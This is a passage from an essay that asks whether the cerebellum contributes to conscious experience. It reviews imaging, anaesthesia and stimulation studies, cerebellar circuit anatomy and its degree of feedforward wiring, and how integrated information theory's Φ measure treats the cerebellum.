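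One of these studies, by Di Perri and colleagues (2016), compared healthy people with three groups of patients: those who were awake but unresponsive, those in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness, and those who had emerged from that state. The more aware the group, the more strongly activity in parts of the cerebellum was related to activity in two areas of the cortex. Because this measures a relationship between the two structures, a change in the cortex alone could produce the differences between groups.

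Coppola, Allanson and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, examined the cerebellum separately. They scanned 18 healthy volunteers, awake and then under moderate sedation, as well as 11 minimally conscious patients and 12 unresponsive patients. For each person, they measured which brain regions rose and fell in activity together during 48-second windows, each starting two seconds after the last, and tracked how the pattern changed. In more conscious people the patterns changed faster on average and in a less predictable order.

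When the team repeated this for each part of the brain, all four measures from the cortex and from the deeper structures clearly separated the levels of consciousness (all p < 0.001). In the cerebellum, the separation was borderline at best, with p-values from 0.05 to 0.09.

A further analysis gave a clearer result for the cerebellum. It compared the shifting patterns with a map of each person's physical connections and measured how unpredictably the match between them varied. Greater unpredictability in the cerebellum went with greater awareness (odds ratio 3.36, p = 0.001). But when Coppola and colleagues put all three parts of the brain into one model, the cortex and the deeper structures still helped to predict awareness (p = 0.01 and p = 0.0003) and the cerebellum no longer clearly did (p = 0.07). Apparently, most of the information about awareness in cerebellar activity was also present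 in the other two parts. The cerebellar analysis included only 40 people, so it could easily have missed a modest independent effect.

The cerebellum may have behaved differently in the unresponsive patients because of how they were injured, whatever its role in consciousness. Eight of the 12 unresponsive patients had suffered a lack of oxygen to the brain, compared with one of the 11 minimally conscious patients, most of whom had head injuries. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells are unusually vulnerable to lack of oxygen.

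### Waking mice with light

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by controlling the cerebellum directly in mice. In *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state*, they used a virus to make Purkinje cells in one part of the vermis respond to light. They then anaesthetised the mice with sevoflurane, a gas common in surgery, and shone light into the cerebellum through an optical fibre. Each group had about five mice.

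Activating the Purkinje cells as soon as the gas stopped made the mice wake significantly sooner, and inhibiting the cells made them wake later. Neither intervention changed how long the mice took to lose consciousness. Under deep anaesthesia, the brain's electrical activity alternates between bursts and near silence. Two minutes of light cut the share of time spent near silence by 80% in the first minute.

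Zhu and colleagues also examined how the signal travels from the cerebellum to the motor cortex. Activating the Purkinje cells made neurons in the motor cortex more active, with an average response of 14.3 on their fluorescence measure. When they chemically silenced one group of cells in the thalamus, the response fell to 0.18. Silencing a second group reduced a smaller response from 1.77 to 0.48. So the signal reaches the motor cortex largely through the thalamus. They did not test whether the mice would still wake sooner with the thalamus silenced, so the study doesn't show whether the waking effect takes the same route.

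This is good evidence that the cerebellum can influence arousal, at least in mice, but weaker evidence about experience. The team judged wakefulness from electrical activity in the brain and muscles, and a pathway that excites the motor cortex might produce signs of waking in the muscles before the animal is aware of anything. Something can also wake an animal sooner without being part of its experience, as an alarm clock does for people.

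### Coppola's case and the reply

Coppola objects partly to a double standard. Researchers take it as evidence for a cortical area's role in consciousness if its activity differs between conscious and unconscious people, if stimulating it changes what someone perceives, or if damage to it alters their experience. The cerebellum meets each of these tests to some degree, but they set it aside because a few people are born without one. In the review, Coppola argues that structures beneath the cortex are probably sufficient for basic feelings, and that the cerebellum belongs, with the cortex, to the "full" neural correlates of consciousness. Coppola doesn't conclude that the cerebellum is necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

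The neural correlate of a particular experience, such as seeing a friend's face, is the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for it. The full correlates are all of these sets combined, across every experience a person could have. A structure counts only if it is in one of these minimal sets, and it can be outside all of them even if disturbing it changes what someone experiences. Coppola's evidence doesn't show that the cerebellum is in one.

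There is plenty of evidence that the cerebellum could change experience by acting on the cortex. Rocchi (2023), in *Cerebellar noninvasive neuromodulation influences the reactivity of the contralateral M1*, describes a standard procedure in which a magnetic pulse over the cerebellum weakens the response of the opposite motor cortex to a second pulse five to seven milliseconds later. *Feasibility of cerebello-cortical stimulation for intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring of cerebellar mutism* reports a similar effect at eight milliseconds in patients under anaesthesia. In *NINscope, a versatile miniscope for multi-region circuit investigations*, stimulating the cerebellum of two mice activated about half of the 4,614 motor-cortex cells recorded.

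Coppola (2025), in *Major theories of consciousness may have been focusing on the wrong part*, an article for general readers, largely accepts that effects like these make the evidence harder to interpret. Coppola compares the problem to unplugging a television, which makes the picture disappear even though the socket wasn't producing it. The comparison applies to the cerebellum at least as well as to the deep structures that Coppola mostly has in mind.

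The reply also works if Coppola is right that structures below the cortex can generate basic feelings, because the cerebellum connects to those structures too. The 2019 *Consensus Paper* lists connections to the hypothalamus and the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that helps regulate arousal. Whether feelings arise in the cortex or below it, the cerebellum could change mood or wakefulness without its own activity being part of what a person feels.

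### The retina as a test case

Coppola's kinds of evidence can establish little on their own, as the example of the retina shows. Retinal activity differs between people who are looking at something and people in a coma with their eyes shut. Pressing gently on a closed eye stimulates the retina and produces a glowing patch. Destroying both retinas removes ordinary sight, a far greater loss than any that follows cerebellar damage. By the standards Coppola applies to the cerebellum, the case for counting the retina as part of visual experience would be even stronger.

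Yet the retina seems only to supply the input for visual experience. People whose eyes no longer work keep their dreams and mental images, and they can see flashes when surgeons stimulate their visual cortex. The retina's activity can also change a great deal while experience stays much the same. The eyes jump several times a second, sweeping the whole image across the retina, but the room appears to stay still. Each retina has a gap where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but nobody sees a hole there.

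Some people who lose colour vision through damage to the cortical area for colour also lose the ability to imagine colours. This suggests that they have lost part of what seeing colour consists in, and not just a source of information about colour.

### Telling contribution from influence

Researchers could ask the same questions about the cerebellum, and the cheapest study would need only interviews. They could prompt people with cerebellar damage at intervals to describe their thoughts, mental images and dreams, as others have done with people with hippocampal damage. If waking perception had changed but dreams and imagery had not, the cerebellum would look more like the retina. If the same quality were missing from perception, dreams and imagery, it would look more like the colour area, although the loss of the cerebellum's influence on the cortex could also explain that result.

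A bypass experiment would be more informative. Researchers could find an adult whose regret or pleasure has been muted since a cerebellar stroke, stimulate the part of the thalamus that used to receive signals from the damaged tissue, and ask whether the old feeling returns. If it did, activity in that tissue could not be even part of the feeling, because the tissue is dead. If it did not, the result would be ambiguous, because crude pulses may not adequately replace the cerebellum's finely timed signals.

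Better technology could only partly settle whether the cerebellum contributes to consciousness. If engineers could record everything a healthy person's cerebellum sends out, switch the cerebellum off and play the recording back perfectly, the rest of the brain would receive exactly the same signals as before. The person would then say exactly the same things, whether or not part of the experience had disappeared. The same difficulty arises for any piece of cortex. Experiments can show that a feeling occurs without the cerebellum, but determining whether a perfect replacement had removed any experience would require a theory of consciousness.

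Step 2 is probably right on present evidence. Every effect of cerebellar stimulation described here could plausibly have arisen through some other structure, and no experiment has shown that an experience depends on activity in the cerebellum itself. But hardly any experiments could have shown this. A credence of 85 to 90% seems reasonable, a little below the 95% used earlier for illustration. It should fall if careful interviews revealed a quality missing from patients' waking life, imagery and dreams, and if repeated attempts to restore it by stimulating the thalamus failed.

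## How the cerebellum is wired, and how far it is feedforward

In Koch's version of step 3, the cerebellum is an almost entirely feedforward circuit made of isolated modules. This describes the main route through the cerebellum fairly well, but anatomists have found feedback at every stage of that route, and the cerebellum is also part of several larger loops through the rest of the brain.

### The path of a signal

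When someone reaches for a cup, the motor cortex sends commands towards the spinal cord. About 40 million fibres leave the human cortex by this route, and Diedrichsen and McDougle write that most send a branch to the pontine nuclei, relay stations in the brainstem. Cells there pass the signal to the cerebellum along axons called mossy fibres. Other mossy fibres come from the spinal cord and carry information about the arm.

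Mossy fibres excite granule cells. *New roles for the cerebellum in health and disease* puts the number of mossy fibres at about 25 million, or one for every 2,000 granule cells. Each granule cell has only about four inputs, often from different sources, so it can respond to a particular combination, such as a command to open the hand while the arm is nearly straight. Theorists think that spreading the input across many more cells makes similar situations easier to tell apart.

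The axon of a granule cell rises towards the surface of the cerebellum and splits into two branches that run in opposite directions. Together they form a parallel fibre, which passes through the flat, fan-shaped dendrites of many Purkinje cells and excites some of them. It also excites basket and stellate cells, small neurons that inhibit the Purkinje cells. Humans have around 15 million Purkinje cells, according to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*. Estimates of how many parallel-fibre inputs each one receives range from about 100,000 to a million.

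Purkinje cells, the only output of the cerebellar cortex, fire spontaneously 50 to 70 times a second. This firing inhibits the cells of the cerebellar nuclei, clusters of neurons deep inside the cerebellum. Each Purkinje cell contacts 30 to 40 nuclear cells, and each nuclear cell receives input from 800 to 900 Purkinje cells. When those Purkinje cells slow down, the nuclear cell fires vigorously, and its signal travels to the brainstem, or through the thalamus to the cerebral cortex.

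Climbing fibres carry the teaching signal from the inferior olive, a structure in the lower brainstem. Each one winds around the dendrites of a Purkinje cell and forms hundreds of synapses with it, but fires at most about three times a second. A Purkinje cell usually has one climbing fibre and sometimes two. When the climbing fibre fires, it weakens the parallel-fibre synapses that were active just beforehand. The next time the same pattern arrives, the Purkinje cell fires less, so the nuclear cells can respond. In the blinking experiment described earlier, mossy fibres carry signals about the tone and climbing fibres carry signals about the puff.

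Many mossy and climbing fibres also send branches straight to the nuclei on their way to the cerebellar cortex. Kebschull, Casoni and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cerebellum Lecture* that this direct path is the cerebellum's primary route, and that the cortex mainly adjusts what passes along it. The nuclei are far smaller than the cortex, with only about 20,000 neurons in each half of a mouse's cerebellum.

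### Maps from electron microscopy

The most detailed evidence about individual connections comes from mice. For *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (2022), Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues cut a piece of mouse cerebellum into 1,176 slices, each about 45 nanometres thick, imaged them with an electron microscope and used machine learning to trace the cells. The piece, about 0.03 cubic millimetres in volume, contained more than 36,000 traceable connections between pairs of cells. Granule cells had 4.4 inputs on average, and a typical mossy-fibre terminal supplied about 15 granule cells. Purkinje cells formed synapses with only about half of the parallel fibres they touched, whereas many models had assumed that they connect with all of them.

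Classic theories also assumed that granule cells pick their inputs at random. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of granule cells shared two or more terminals more often than chance would predict. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, found that pairs in a different part of the mouse cerebellum shared any terminal less often than chance would predict. They completely traced only 53 granule cells, and the two teams counted different kinds of sharing, so it is too early to say which pattern is typical. For the granule cells' outputs, Holtrup, Khajeh and Lee (2026), in *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells*, reanalysed Nguyen's map and concluded that each Purkinje cell connects with a largely random half of the parallel fibres within reach.

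These maps cannot show how feedforward the cerebellum is. Nguyen and colleagues set out to trace the forward connections, from mossy fibres to granule cells and from granule cells to Purkinje cells. Such a small block also doesn't reveal where a mossy fibre started. A terminal in it might belong to a fibre from the spinal cord, or to one from the cerebellar nuclei, a few millimetres away, that carries the cerebellum's output back in. Most of the evidence about feedback comes from experiments that trace or stimulate particular fibres.

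### Microzones

A microzone is a narrow strip of cerebellar cortex, running from front to back, whose Purkinje cells receive closely correlated climbing-fibre signals. These Purkinje cells also tend to fire together and converge on the same nuclear cells. A microzone, its patch of the olive and its group of nuclear cells together form a cerebellar module. Different modules can have different functions. In one small lobe of the mouse cerebellum, for example, separate populations of Purkinje cells control fast and slow eye movements.

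Distant microzones hardly interact because few connections run between them. Purkinje axons run to the nuclei, and their side branches usually stay near the parent cell. The inhibitory neurons of the cerebellar cortex also have fairly local connections. The cerebellum has no equivalent of the long fibre bundles that join areas of the cerebral cortex.

Neighbouring microzones are less separate. Parallel fibres cross them at right angles, so a single granule cell can excite Purkinje cells in several microzones. Whether this counts against modularity depends on how the granule cells are classified. If each belongs to the microzone above it, many of its synapses are in other microzones. If granule cells are a shared input layer, the microzones receive some of the same signals but don't influence one another through these fibres.

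The anatomists' definition of a module also differs from the one given earlier, which requires strong interaction within the module. Purkinje cells can share a climbing-fibre signal and a target without affecting each other much. It is well established that distant microzones interact weakly, but showing that the cells within each microzone interact strongly requires separate evidence.

### Three claims to keep apart

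Descriptions of the cerebellum often combine several claims. Constantin's blog essay *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* describes a feedforward chain of excitatory cells with inhibitory loops attached, organised into nearly self-contained modules, and contrasts this with the many recurrent loops of the cerebral cortex. Each of these claims is reasonable, but some could be true and others false. Picturing the circuit as a diagram, with a dot for each cell and an arrow for each synapse, helps to test them.

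A strictly feedforward circuit has no loops in such a diagram. A single loop among billions of cells would disqualify a circuit, so a useful measure has to allow for degrees. One option is the share of cells that lie on at least one loop. Another is the smallest share of synapses that would have to be deleted to remove every loop. These two measures can differ greatly for the same circuit.

Researchers can measure how modular a circuit is by dividing its cells into groups and comparing the share of synapses that connect cells in the same group with the share expected if the same cells were connected at random. Strong synapses should count for more than weak ones.

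The circuit lacks excitatory recurrence if no loops remain after deleting all the inhibitory cells. If some do remain, their strength determines how much they amplify and prolong activity. Suppose every 100 spikes sent around a loop bring back 50. Those 50 bring back 25, and so on, so the total approaches 200 and activity soon dies away. In general, a loop that returns a fraction *g* of its activity on each pass multiplies the original input by 1/(1 − *g*). As *g* approaches one, the activity lasts longer, and at one it can continue without any input.

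Two inhibitory connections in a row complicate this test. If cell A inhibits B, and B inhibits C, then more activity in A leads to more activity in C. A loop with an even number of inhibitory connections can therefore reinforce activity much as an excitatory loop does, while a loop with an odd number damps it.

A feedforward circuit has no loops, so it cannot have excitatory recurrence. A circuit with many loops can also lack excitatory recurrence, and either kind of circuit can be modular or not.

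### Feedback inside the cerebellum

The cerebellum contains loops from the first stage onwards. *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence, most of it from rodents. Granule cells give rise to parallel fibres, which excite Golgi cells, which in turn inhibit granule cells. This loop has one inhibitory link, so it damps activity. There is only one Golgi cell for every several hundred or thousand granule cells, but each Golgi cell's axon branches widely. Gap junctions, which let current pass directly between cells, also connect Golgi cells to one another.

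Because of the Golgi cells, most granule cells probably lie on some loop, so the cerebellar cortex is largely recurrent when measured by the share of cells on loops. It looks much more feedforward when measured by the share of synapses one would have to delete to break the loops. The human cerebellum has 15 million Purkinje cells, each with at least 100,000 parallel-fibre inputs. That makes more than a trillion synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells, and one could break the Golgi loops without deleting any of them. Koch's phrase "almost entirely feedforward" is defensible only by the second measure.

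Basket and stellate cells inhibit one another as well as Purkinje cells. For *Structured Connectivity in Cerebellar Inhibitory Networks*, Rieubland, Roth and Häusser (2014) recorded from several basket and stellate cells at once. They found that the chemical synapses between these cells tended to form feedforward triplets, in which one cell inhibits two others and one of those two inhibits the other, so that no loop forms. But many of the same cells also have electrical synapses, which generally carry current both ways.

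Purkinje cells send side branches back into the cerebellar cortex. When researchers activated Purkinje cells with light in adult animals, they recorded inhibition in other Purkinje cells, in granule cells and in several types of inhibitory neuron, including about 16 to 30% of the basket and stellate cells tested. Jun and colleagues report that these connections generally reach only nearby cells in the same front-to-back plane, but *Purkinje cell microzones mediate distinct kinematics of a single movement* (2023) notes that in the vermis they can extend across several folds of the surface. In young animals, waves of activity travel along chains of connected Purkinje cells. These waves disappear as the cerebellum matures, even though working connections remain, so a wiring diagram alone would not show how active a loop is.

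A longer loop runs through the inferior olive. Besides the excitatory cells that carry the cerebellum's output, the nuclei contain small inhibitory cells that project to the olive. As an animal learns, its Purkinje cells begin to pause at the right moment, and the nuclear cells fire more and inhibit the olive. This reduces the climbing-fibre signal that caused the learning. According to *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex*, silencing the nuclei with a drug should make the olive more excitable, make climbing fibres fire more often and reduce the ordinary firing of Purkinje cells. The olive lies in the brainstem, so this loop counts as internal only if one treats the olive as part of the cerebellar system.

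The nuclei also send fibres back to the cerebellar cortex, and some of these are inhibitory. *A novel inhibitory nucleo-cortical circuit controls cerebellar Golgi cell activity* showed that activating the inhibitory fibres with light silences some Golgi cells, which may free granule cells to fire.

Others are excitatory, which is the most important exception to the textbook picture. Gao, Proietti-Onori and colleagues (2016), in *Excitatory Cerebellar Nucleocortical Circuit Provides Internal Amplification during Associative Conditioning*, studied the part of the mouse cerebellum that controls learned blinking. They injected one dye into the cerebellar cortex and another into the red nucleus, a midbrain structure that helps control movement. The dyes travelled back along axons to the cell bodies. Of 88 nuclear cells that projected to the cerebellar cortex, 74 also projected to the red nucleus.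 The cerebellar cortex therefore receives a copy of the command sent out to produce the blink.

These fibres end as mossy fibres. In slices of tissue, activating them with a flash of light made the granule cells they contacted fire about 82% of the time. In living mice that had learned to blink at a signal, activating the fibres made the blink larger and inhibiting them made it smaller. Learning also increased the density of the fibres' terminals.

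The loop amplifies the blink through two inhibitory links. Nuclear cells excite granule cells, which excite basket and stellate cells. These inhibit Purkinje cells, which then inhibit the nuclear cells less, so they fire more. The feedback also stays mostly within modules of the matching chemical type. In the three regions that Gao and colleagues checked, roughly 90% of the terminals lay in strips with the same chemical marking as the part of the nucleus they came from. This is some of the best evidence that cells within a module interact strongly.

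Nobody knows how common these fibres are across the whole cerebellum. The terminals that Gao and colleagues studied lack a protein called VGluT1. In Han's small sample, from a region where these fibres occur, 57 of 166 mossy-fibre terminals lacked it, so at most about a third could belong to such fibres. The true share is probably much lower, because many mossy fibres from the spinal cord also lack the protein.

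### Is there any excitatory recurrence?

There is reinforcing feedback inside the cerebellum, but all the examples so far depend on inhibitory cells. This is because granule cells are only known to excite inhibitory cells, including Purkinje, Golgi, basket and stellate cells. Any loop that includes a granule cell must therefore also include an inhibitory cell, however far the loop extends into the rest of the brain. Granule cells make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons, so nearly all of its neurons are excluded from purely excitatory loops.

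Unipolar brush cells are a possible exception. These excitatory cells sit in the same layer as the granule cells, and some excite one another. They are common in the parts of the cerebellum that help with balance and rare in most others. But each has a single short dendrite and receives excitation from either a single mossy-fibre terminal or another brush cell. If this is true of every brush cell, a closed ring of them would be useless, because each cell's only excitatory input would come from the cell before it and no outside signal could excite the ring. They more likely form chains. A single brush cell can also turn a brief input into a longer response, so activity that outlasts its input does not prove there is a loop.

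This gives step 3 a firmer basis than the word "feedforward" does. Golgi cells alone show that the cerebellum is not strictly feedforward, but a route by which one granule cell could excite another without an inhibitory cell in between is much harder to find. A theory of consciousness can still distinguish the cerebellum from the cortex if it requires excitatory recurrence, but not if it requires only feedback of some kind.

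Even a complete map of synapses would leave out some interactions. Electron microscopy shows no ordinary synapses between climbing fibres and basket or stellate cells, but climbing fibres still influence these cells through neurotransmitter that spills out of nearby synapses. Purkinje cells can also affect their neighbours through the electric fields they generate, which helps them synchronise their firing. These effects are short-range, so they do little to connect distant microzones, but they are another reason not to treat a microzone as a set of independent channels.

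### Loops through the rest of the brain

The larger loops begin and end outside the cerebellum. Signals from the cerebral cortex travel through the pontine nuclei to the cerebellum, then from the cerebellar nuclei to the thalamus and back to the cortex. Anatomists often describe these as closed loops, in which a cerebellar region sends its output to the cortical area that supplies its input. *Networking of the Human Cerebellum* describes them as parallel channels in which signals stay separate throughout the loop.

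That description is probably too simple. Diedrichsen and McDougle point to evidence that several cortical areas send signals to the same cerebellar region, especially in regions involved in cognition, and that in mice each cerebellar area projects back to several cortical areas. The hand area of the human motor cortex is connected with two separate parts of the cerebellum. So two distant microzones with no direct connection could still influence each other through the cortex. Most of the human evidence comes from brain scans that show which regions are active together. These scans mainly reflect signals from the cortex to the cerebellum, so researchers know less about the return path in people.

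The shortcut through the nuclei makes some of these loops purely excitatory. A cell in the cerebral cortex can excite a pontine cell, which excites a nuclear cell through a side branch of its mossy fibre. The nuclear cell excites the thalamus, which excites the cortex again. The cerebellar nuclei also form a shorter loop with the red nucleus. They project to it, and Kebschull and colleagues list branches from red-nucleus cells among their inputs. The cerebellum therefore takes part in excitatory recurrence, but through its relatively few nuclear cells. The billions of granule cells can only adjust the activity in these loops, through the Purkinje cells.

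One such loop appears to help the brain hold a plan. In *A cortico-cerebellar loop for motor planning* (2018), which Diedrichsen and McDougle summarise, Gao, Davis and colleagues studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons in a frontal area of the cortex sustained activity that prepared the movement, and this activity depended on output from the cerebellum. Disturbing that output during the delay disrupted the plan but not the mouse's ability to make the movement. Another team found a similar effect in mice that had to accumulate sensory evidence before deciding.

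These results make it hard to treat the cerebellum as a device that receives a signal, processes it once and passes it on. At least for a short time, the cerebral cortex cannot sustain its activity without the cerebellum. But disturbing the cerebellum's output does not show which cerebellar cells are responsible. The nuclei might sustain the plan with excitation that arrives by the shortcut, while the granule and Purkinje cells only tune it. Or the cerebellar cortex might be essential, with learned pauses in Purkinje firing releasing the nuclei from inhibition at the right moment. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to silence the cerebellar cortex during the delay while keeping the nuclei at their usual average level of activity.

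Even when cut off from the rest of the brain, the cerebellum contains many loops. Most of them damp activity and at least one amplifies it, but there is no known excitatory loop of any importance. Any ring of cells looks feedforward if someone cuts it and examines one piece, so it is more useful to ask whether a structure keeps its excitatory loops after the cut, as the cerebral cortex does.

### The cerebral cortex in the same terms

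Most neurons in the cerebral cortex are excitatory, and many of their synapses are on other excitatory cells nearby. A small patch of cortex therefore contains many short excitatory loops, along with inhibitory cells that keep activity from growing uncontrollably. The hippocampus, whose cortex is older and simpler, is a clear example. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* (2025) cites an electron-microscope study that found a high rate of connections among the excitatory cells of one hippocampal region. Granule cells in the cerebellum have no comparable connections with one another.

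Long-range connections in the cortex also tend to run both ways. Signals from the eye pass through a series of visual areas, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* (Orpwood, 2025) describes several theories that give such feedback a central role in conscious perception. *Cortical-Subcortical Loops in Sensory Processing* (Happel, Hechavarria and de Hoz, 2022) describes extensive feedback between the cortex and the structures below it. The cortex is modular to some degree, since it has specialised areas, such as those for colour and faces. But fibres join these areas directly, so they are much less isolated from each other than distant microzones are.

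Comparing the cerebellum with the "thalamocortical system" may be unfair, because that term includes the cortex's loops through the thalamus, while the usual description of the cerebellum leaves out its own loops through the thalamus. A system defined to include the cerebellum, pons, thalamus and cortex would have recurrence throughout. But the cortex and cerebellum would still differ locally, because each small patch of cortex contains excitatory loops that don't pass through the thalamus.

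The cortex also has cell types and layers that differ considerably between areas, whereas the cerebellum repeats much the same circuit throughout. The repetition is less exact than textbooks once suggested. Brush cells are concentrated in a few lobes, strips of Purkinje cells differ in their chemistry and firing, and nearly all Purkinje cells in humans have several main dendrites, while fewer do in mice. Still, no known regional difference gives any part of the cerebellum the dense excitatory recurrence of the cortex.

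| Feature | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Most common neurons | Granule cells, with about four excitatory inputs each | Excitatory cells, typically with thousands of inputs each |
| Targets of those neurons | Inhibitory cells only, as far as is known | Excitatory and inhibitory cells |
| Local excitatory loops | None known through granule cells | Common |
| Feedback that damps activity | Golgi cells; nuclei to olive | Local inhibitory cells |
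| Feedback that reinforces activity | Nuclei to granule cells, by way of inhibitory cells | Direct excitation between cells |
| Links between distant regions | Few direct ones; mostly through other structures | Many, often in both directions |
| Part in loops through the thalamus | Yes, returning by way of the pons | Yes, with direct connections both ways |
| Variation between regions | Modest | Considerable |

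## Integrated information theory's explanation

The best-known version of step 3 comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi created and Koch has done much to promote. Its central claim is that a system is conscious to the extent that the whole does something beyond what its parts do separately. On this view, the cerebellum's many parts do too little together for it to be conscious.

### How the theory measures integration

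Tononi starts with the example of a digital camera whose sensor has a million light detectors, each either on or off. The sensor has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, enough to respond differently to every frame of every film ever made, yet nobody thinks the camera sees anything. Each detector works independently, so cutting the sensor into a million pieces wouldn't change how any of them responds. Visual experience can't be divided this way, because nobody can see the left half of a scene independently of the right half. Tononi concludes that consciousness requires a system that has many possible states and can't be divided into independent parts.

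*An information integration theory of consciousness* turns this idea into a measure. Divide a set of elements into two parts, A and B. Set A's outputs at random, so that every pattern is equally likely, and see how much B's state depends on them. The effective information from A to B is

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state in bits. Since A's outputs are random, anything A and B have in common must come from A's effect on B. Then do the same from B to A and add the two results.

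Suppose A and B are single cells, each on or off, and each copies the other's previous state. When A is set at random, A and B each have 1 bit of entropy. The pair together also has only 1 bit, because A's state determines B's next state. So EI(A→B) is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. EI(B→A) is also 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. If B copies A but B has no effect on A, the total is 1 bit.

Larger systems can be divided in many ways, and Φ depends on the weakest link, the division across which the least information passes relative to the most that the smaller part could carry. Without that adjustment, the weakest link would often be a cut that removes a single element, because one element can't exchange much information. Φ is the unadjusted number of bits that cross the weakest link. A complex is a set of elements with Φ above zero that isn't contained in a larger set with a higher Φ. Tononi treats each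 complex as a subject of experience, and an element contributes to an experience only if it belongs to the complex that has that experience.

Four cells could form two unconnected pairs, A with B and C with D, in which each cell copies its partner. No information crosses a cut between the pairs, so the four cells together have a Φ of zero. Each pair has a Φ of 2 bits and is a complex. A thousand such pairs would be a thousand complexes of 2 bits each.

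### Tononi's model of the cerebellum

Tononi applied the same reasoning to the cerebellum using a network of 24 elements, divided into three modules of eight. Each module formed its own complex, with a Φ of 20 bits. For comparison, he started with random connections and had a computer adjust them to make Φ as high as possible, which produced a network with 74 bits. Elements in that network had different patterns of connections, but every element could reach every other. Φ fell considerably when he made the connections uniform or rearranged them into small modules.

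Adding one more module to the three-module model cerebellum, or a million more, would not raise Φ, because little information would cross the cut between each new module and the rest. More neurons increase Φ only if they are connected so that substantial information crosses every possible cut. The theory thus explains why the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons might contribute so little to experience.

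The model illustrates this principle but is not evidence about the cerebellum. It contains nothing that corresponds to granule cells or Purkinje cells, and Tononi built the modules in from the start. The cerebellum matches the model only partly. Distant microzones interact weakly, as the model requires, but parallel fibres run across neighbouring microzones.

Another of Tononi's examples suggests that, by the 2004 measure, parallel fibres might join neighbouring microzones into larger complexes. In this example, one element sends one-way connections to three others, which are not connected to each other, and the four form a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits. A granule cell that excites Purkinje cells in several microzones is connected in much the same way. The Φ of the larger complexes could still be low, but it would have to be calculated from the actual connections.

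### Why loops through the cerebellum stay outside

The cerebellum also exchanges signals with the cortex, but this need not make it part of the brain's main complex, the one with the highest Φ. Tononi modelled this exchange by attaching many parallel loops to a main complex. The loops could alter its Φ, but they generally didn't become part of it.

Suppose, for example, that the main complex has 100 on-off cells and a Φ of 50 bits. A signal leaves it from one cell, passes through a chain of ten outside cells, each copying the one before, and re-enters at another cell. At most 1 bit at a time crosses in each direction, so cutting off the loop removes at most 2 bits, although its ten cells could carry 10. The main complex and loop together therefore have a Φ of only about 2 bits. The original 100 cells remain a complex of their own, and the loop can influence their experience without contributing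 to it.

Tononi uses the same idea to explain the effects of practice. Someone learning a new task is aware of every detail, but as they improve, insulated loops take over parts of the task and the details drop out of awareness. The idea also lets the theory accommodate the finding by Coppola and colleagues that cerebellar activity varies somewhat with a person's level of consciousness, since activity in a loop attached to the main complex should change when activity in the complex does. Coppola and colleagues suggest that their finding may be controversial, partly because of what integrated information theory initially claimed about the cerebellum.

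Unlike the loops in the model, real loops converge and branch. Still, the argument looks fairly strong for granule cells. Only about 25 million mossy fibres supply tens of billions of them, so the granule cells exchange very little information with the rest of the brain relative to their number.

The cerebellar nuclei are harder to exclude from the main complex because their few cells lie directly on excitatory loops through the thalamus. Under the theory, they could in principle belong to the complex even if the rest of the cerebellum does not, but nobody has done the calculation.

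### How the explanation changed

In 2004, Tononi attributed the cerebellum's small contribution to consciousness to its modularity. He expected it to form many small complexes with a low Φ rather than none. This explanation did not depend on the cerebellum being feedforward, and the same paper gives a Φ of 10 bits to a chain of four elements in which signals travel only one way.

Later versions of the theory score cuts differently. *System Integrated Information* (2023) requires every part of a system to both affect the rest and be affected by it. To test this, one cuts each part's inputs, outputs, or both. A one-way connection by itself now does not count as integration, because at least one cut makes no difference.

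Tononi and Koch use this requirement to show that a strictly feedforward network has a Φ of zero. External inputs alone determine the state of the first layer, so the rest of the network doesn't affect it, and it cannot be part of a complex. Once that layer is excluded, the same reasoning excludes the second, and so on through the network. The last layer also cannot be part of a complex, because it doesn't affect the rest of the network.

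| Circuit | Φ in 2004 | Φ in later versions |
|---|---|---|
| B copies A | 1 bit | Zero |
| A and B copy each other | 2 bits | Above zero |
| One-way chain of four elements | 10 bits | Zero |
| One-way chain with a loop in the middle | Above zero for the whole chain | Above zero only for cells on the loop |

The last row shows what each version implies for a circuit with some feedback. In the 2004 version, feedback could raise a score that was already above zero. In later versions, cells can belong to the same complex only if signals can travel from each cell to every other. A single feedback connection can therefore create a complex, but it doesn't make the whole circuit a complex.

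The cerebellum easily has enough feedback that its Φ is not automatically zero. Most granule cells probably lie on a loop through a Golgi cell. These loops count even though Golgi cells are inhibitory, because Φ depends on whether one cell affects another, and silencing a cell affects it. So the lack of excitatory loops among granule cells, which is the clearest anatomical contrast with the cortex, plays no direct part in this theory.

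Supporters need a reason other than feedforward wiring to give the cerebellum a low Φ. Tononi and Koch's 2015 article introduces the zero score for feedforward networks but still relies on the cerebellum's small, largely independent modules. Supporters could also appeal to uniformity, since their simulations give a low Φ when connections are weak or homogeneous, and a Golgi cell sends broadly similar inhibition to a great many granule cells. Koch later described the cerebellum as almost entirely feedforward, which suggests a stronger conclusion than the theory supports, because a network with any feedback is not guaranteed a Φ of zero.

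In later versions of the theory, complexes can no longer overlap. If two candidate sets share a cell, only the set with the higher Φ counts as a complex. But Tononi and Koch accept that a brain may contain minor complexes alongside the major one, so the cerebellum could still contain many small ones.

The theory's mathematics is still changing. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) present version 4.0, and *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) revises its central measure again. Under both, a single unit cannot be divided, so all the information it specifies about itself counts as integrated. A neuron that affects its own next state might therefore have a Φ above zero even in a circuit with no loops between cells.

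### Has anyone measured Φ in the cerebellum?

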